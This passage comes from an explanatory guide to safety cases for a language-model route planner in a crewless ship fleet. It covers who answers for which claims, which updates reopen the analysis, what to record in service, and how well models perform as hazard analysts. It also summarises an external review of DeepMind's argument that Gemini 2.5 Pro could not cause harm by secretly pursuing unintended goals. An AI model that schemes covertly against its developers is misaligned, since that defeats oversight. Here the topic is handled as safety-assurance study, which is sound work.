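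Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have reviewed risk cases and rejected them. They add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This history does not show that using both would work badly. The rejection is a more serious objection, but it is hard to weigh because the paper does not give the authorities' reasons.

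*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to do this, and that Gemini did not have both.

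The reviewers looked for cases where severe harm had occurred without stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Both were accidents, but they show that ordinary oversight can let through a single disastrous change. The reviewers also judged the test results to be moderate evidence about the tasks tested and only weak evidence about the model in use. They then wrote three counter-cases against relying on behavioural tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the product without evidence about the organisation that made it.

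Six people each spent about a day a week on this for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in a real decision, so some of the gaps they found may have had unpublished answers. Even so, four person-months of work costs little compared with a ship.

For the fleet, a second team might point out that the planner and the route checker get their warnings through the same data supplier. The operator calls the two sources independent because the checker no longer uses the planner's list, but a fault at the supplier would hide a wreck from both. The authority could then require a second supplier. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers work out how the system could cause harm before they read the developer's analysis, so that the analysis does not limit what they look for.

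### Who can answer for what

A safety case for the fleet will contain claims from several organisations, and each claim needs somebody who can defend it. The table shows one workable way to divide this responsibility. The law may assign liability differently after an accident.

| Organisation | Can answer for | Cannot answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Tests of the base model, its known weaknesses and changes between versions | The fine-tuned planner's behaviour on a particular coast |
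| Developer that fine-tunes it | The added training data, the comparison with the base model and the planner's test results | What the base model learned from data the provider keeps secret |
| Ship operator | The ship in use, the controls, the supervisors' workload and the remaining risk | Weaknesses that the provider or developer hid from it |
| Maritime authority | Whether the case meets the standard for ships, and the conditions of approval | The base model's effects in other industries |
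| National AI body | Weaknesses that could affect many industries using the same base model | Whether a particular route has enough water |

Feakins and colleagues explain that safety engineers use the term *duty holder* for whoever decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In the fleet this should be the operator, because it sets the deadlines and decides how many ships each supervisor watches. The supervisor, as the ship's master, has to approve every plan. It is fair to hold them responsible for approving a plan without reading it, but not for failing to notice a wreck that nothing on their screen showed.

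The national AI body's role follows the division of work between regulators that McDermid, Jia and Habli suggest. If three shipping companies reported that the same base model misread dates, a maritime authority might not know that hospitals and railways also used it. Someone other than the provider needs to warn them, because the provider has a commercial reason not to.

Approval in one country may not be enough. Twomey (2025), in *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure*, notes that without a mandatory international code, developers and operators of crewless ships have had to deal separately with national regulators, whose requirements can differ. The voluntary MASS Code may reduce these differences, but before testing starts, the operator of a fleet that trades between two countries should ask both authorities what evidence they want.

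### Changes that reopen the analysis

Under the MASS Code, the company should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment when the concept of operations changes. The operator can decide in advance which parts each type of change would affect. In the table, *prompt* means the standing instructions that the software sends to the planner with every order.

| Change | What could be different | Work to repeat |
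|---|---|---|
| New version of the base model | Any ability or weakness | Collect evidence about the new version, fine-tune it, compare it with the new planner, review the causes in the HAZOP and the loss scenarios in the STPA, run all the tests, and measure again how often the controls fail together. |
| New training data | The planner's habits, even on orders unlike the new examples | Audit the data, compare the new planner with the old one and the base model, and run all the tests. |
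| Changed prompt | How the planner handles every order | Compare results under both prompts and run all the tests. Repeat the HAZOP if the planner's task or output changes. |
| Compressed weights | Answers that were already close to going wrong | Compare the planner before and after compression, and run all the tests on the compressed version. |
| New sea area | Tides, buoys, warning formats and places to stop | Redefine the limits of use, repeat the HAZOP and STPA for the new waters, test with local orders, and check the charts and data feeds. |

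Every row also ends with a revision of the safety case. The table includes prompt changes because the ship-officer exam described earlier showed how much the wording around a question can matter. The new sea area needs the most analysis even though the model stays the same, because a route that was safe in one place may be dangerous in another.

Frequent updates also mean that no version is in service long enough to provide much evidence that it is safe. If the developer replaces the planner every three months, each version draws up only about 500 plans. Even if all 500 are safe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/500 on the rate of unsafe plans, or 12 a year at the fleet's usual volume. Years of safe operation with earlier versions do not lower that figure unless the operator can show that the new version behaves the same way.

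The developer can reduce the work of rerunning 3,000 tests by having a program apply most of the pass-or-fail rules and having navigators concentrate on the plans that differ from the previous version's. It can reuse the same orders only if it has not trained or corrected the planner on them.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that a company that depends on another company's model may not control when that model is updated. A developer can avoid this by running downloaded weights on its own computers. A developer that uses a model over the internet should have a contract that fixes the version, and should check that the provider keeps to it.

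One check is to send the planner the same 50 orders every morning and compare the answers with stored ones. If an update changed the answers to 5% of orders, there would be a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) that at least one of the 50 answers would change. The developer would first have to measure how much the answers vary from day to day without an update, because ordinary variation would otherwise cause false alarms.

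### What to record in service

Barrett and colleagues argue that a safety case should state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. The operator can use that principle to decide what to record in addition to the inputs, model versions and rejected plans already mentioned:

- every plan that the planner produces, with the versions of the prompt, route checker and charts behind it
- the reason for each rejection by the checker or the supervisor
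- how long the supervisor spent on each plan and how many ships they were watching
- the depth the ship measured along the route and the depth the checker had predicted
- each warning that the planner missed or misread, even if another control caught it

Each item can undermine a particular claim. Suppose the safety case relies on simulator sessions in which supervisors spent five minutes on a plan and caught most of the planted errors. If the records show that supervisors now spend 40 seconds, those results no longer apply, even if no ship has come to harm. If the measured depth is well below the predicted depth, the chart or the tide calculation may be wrong.

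The operator should set the limits before the ships sail, because after a year without an accident people can easily explain away a shallow reading. When a record crosses a limit, somebody has to add the problem to the *hazard log*, the running list of hazards and the response to each, and decide whether the ships may keep sailing in the meantime. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside auditors monitor whether the safety case still holds, and that approval be withdrawn as soon as new evidence invalidates it. The fleet could then have to go back to plans drawn by navigators until the operator has repaired the safety case.

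New hazards may also arise outside the planner. Twomey argues that the search for hazards has to continue throughout a crewless ship's life and cover emergencies as well as normal operation. One case study in the thesis is a fire in the onshore control centre, which would leave several ships unsupervised at once.

### Language models as hazard analysts

A HAZOP that takes nine half-day sessions is hard to repeat after every update, so a developer may be tempted to give the job to a language model. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model on the same diagram of pipes and instruments, using a standard set of instructions. Their worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one that experts had prepared, and the cheapest worksheet cost about one US cent.

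Yet at most 37% of the scenarios were valid. Gemini produced the most, at 34 per worksheet, of which about 13 would have been valid even at the 37% rate. A worksheet can evidently look like an expert's and still be mostly wrong, so a similarity score is a poor test of an automated analyst. The models also mostly proposed procedures as safeguards. For the fleet, one such safeguard would be "the supervisor should check the list", but the list itself may be missing a wreck.

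In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini each carry out STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) on their own. FRAM examines how everyday variations in people's work can combine to cause trouble. ChatGPT generally did better, but neither model considered the system as a whole or followed up properly on its earlier answers. The second failing is especially damaging in STPA because each step builds on the one before. For example, each unsafe control action must be linked to the hazards identified earlier.

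Better instructions may help. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) studied a portable system for producing drinking water. They split the task into several prompts, gave the model worked examples and had experts review the results. They treat the model as an aid in the early stages of a HAZOP.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, which includes newer models, applies STPA to its own analysis tool and derives 29 principles for it. Of these, 21 concern what the tool writes, such as not inventing safety standards, and eight concern the software around the model, such as recording which version produced a result. The paper then counts how many of the principles appeared when pairs of models analysed the tool. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 18 of the 21 writing principles and all eight software principles, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini covered 12 and three.

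This suggests that newer models do better, but it is a weak test of the quality of their analysis. The count came from a program that searched for key phrases, which can also appear in a poor analysis. Over three runs, the GPT-4o pair covered an average of three of the eight principles when its instructions included all 29, and 4.7 when they included none, so part of the gap between the pairs may come from how each handled long instructions.

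For three ordinary systems (a car's emergency brake, a medical pump and a drone's automatic landing), the average number of unsafe control actions that models listed per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4. The longer list could contain more real dangers, more padding or both. An engineer who spent three minutes on each item would need about nine hours to check it.

Another model, DeepSeek-V3, cut eight entries short. The tool recorded them as "not applicable" and kept a trace of what had happened. An engineer who missed the trace could think those entries meant there was no danger, so a tool for the fleet should mark them as unfinished.

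Current models are probably better still, but none of these studies shows a model completing a sound hazard analysis without expert review. A developer that wants to rely on a current model should therefore test it first.

### An analyst with the planner's blind spots

Even a good model can miss hazards in a system built on it. Suppose the planner's base model wrongly treats charted depths as measured from mean sea level instead of a low-tide level. If the developer uses the same base model to list what could go wrong with the planner's depths, the list will omit this mistake because the same error affects the analysis. If the developer also uses it to write the test orders and grade the answers, the safety case will contain a hazard analysis, tests and results that agree because they share the error. This is a common-mode failure in the analysis. Using a model from another company reduces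 the danger but does not remove it, since models from different companies also share errors.

An AI draft can also narrow what people look for. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that engineers who start from an AI draft spend most of their time checking what it contains and little on what it omits. They may also drop a hazard of their own because the model did not list it. In a hypothetical case, a team finds 70% of the hazards on its own and a model independently finds 50%, so together they find 85% (1 − 0.3 × 0.5). If reading the model's draft first halves the team's own rate to 35%, the total falls to 67.5%, slightly less than the team would have found without the model.

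Siddique's account is a theory, and nobody has yet measured the size of these effects in safety engineering. It draws on research in other fields, including an experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Even so, people can easily take the precaution of doing their own analysis first and then using the model to look for gaps in it.

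The developer can test a model for this role by removing 20 known hazards from the fleet's finished HAZOP and asking the model to find what is missing. Some of the 20 should come from mistakes the planner's base model has made, because a related model is most likely to overlook those. If the model finds 15 of the 20 but misses all five that came from the base model, the developer should choose a different analyst.
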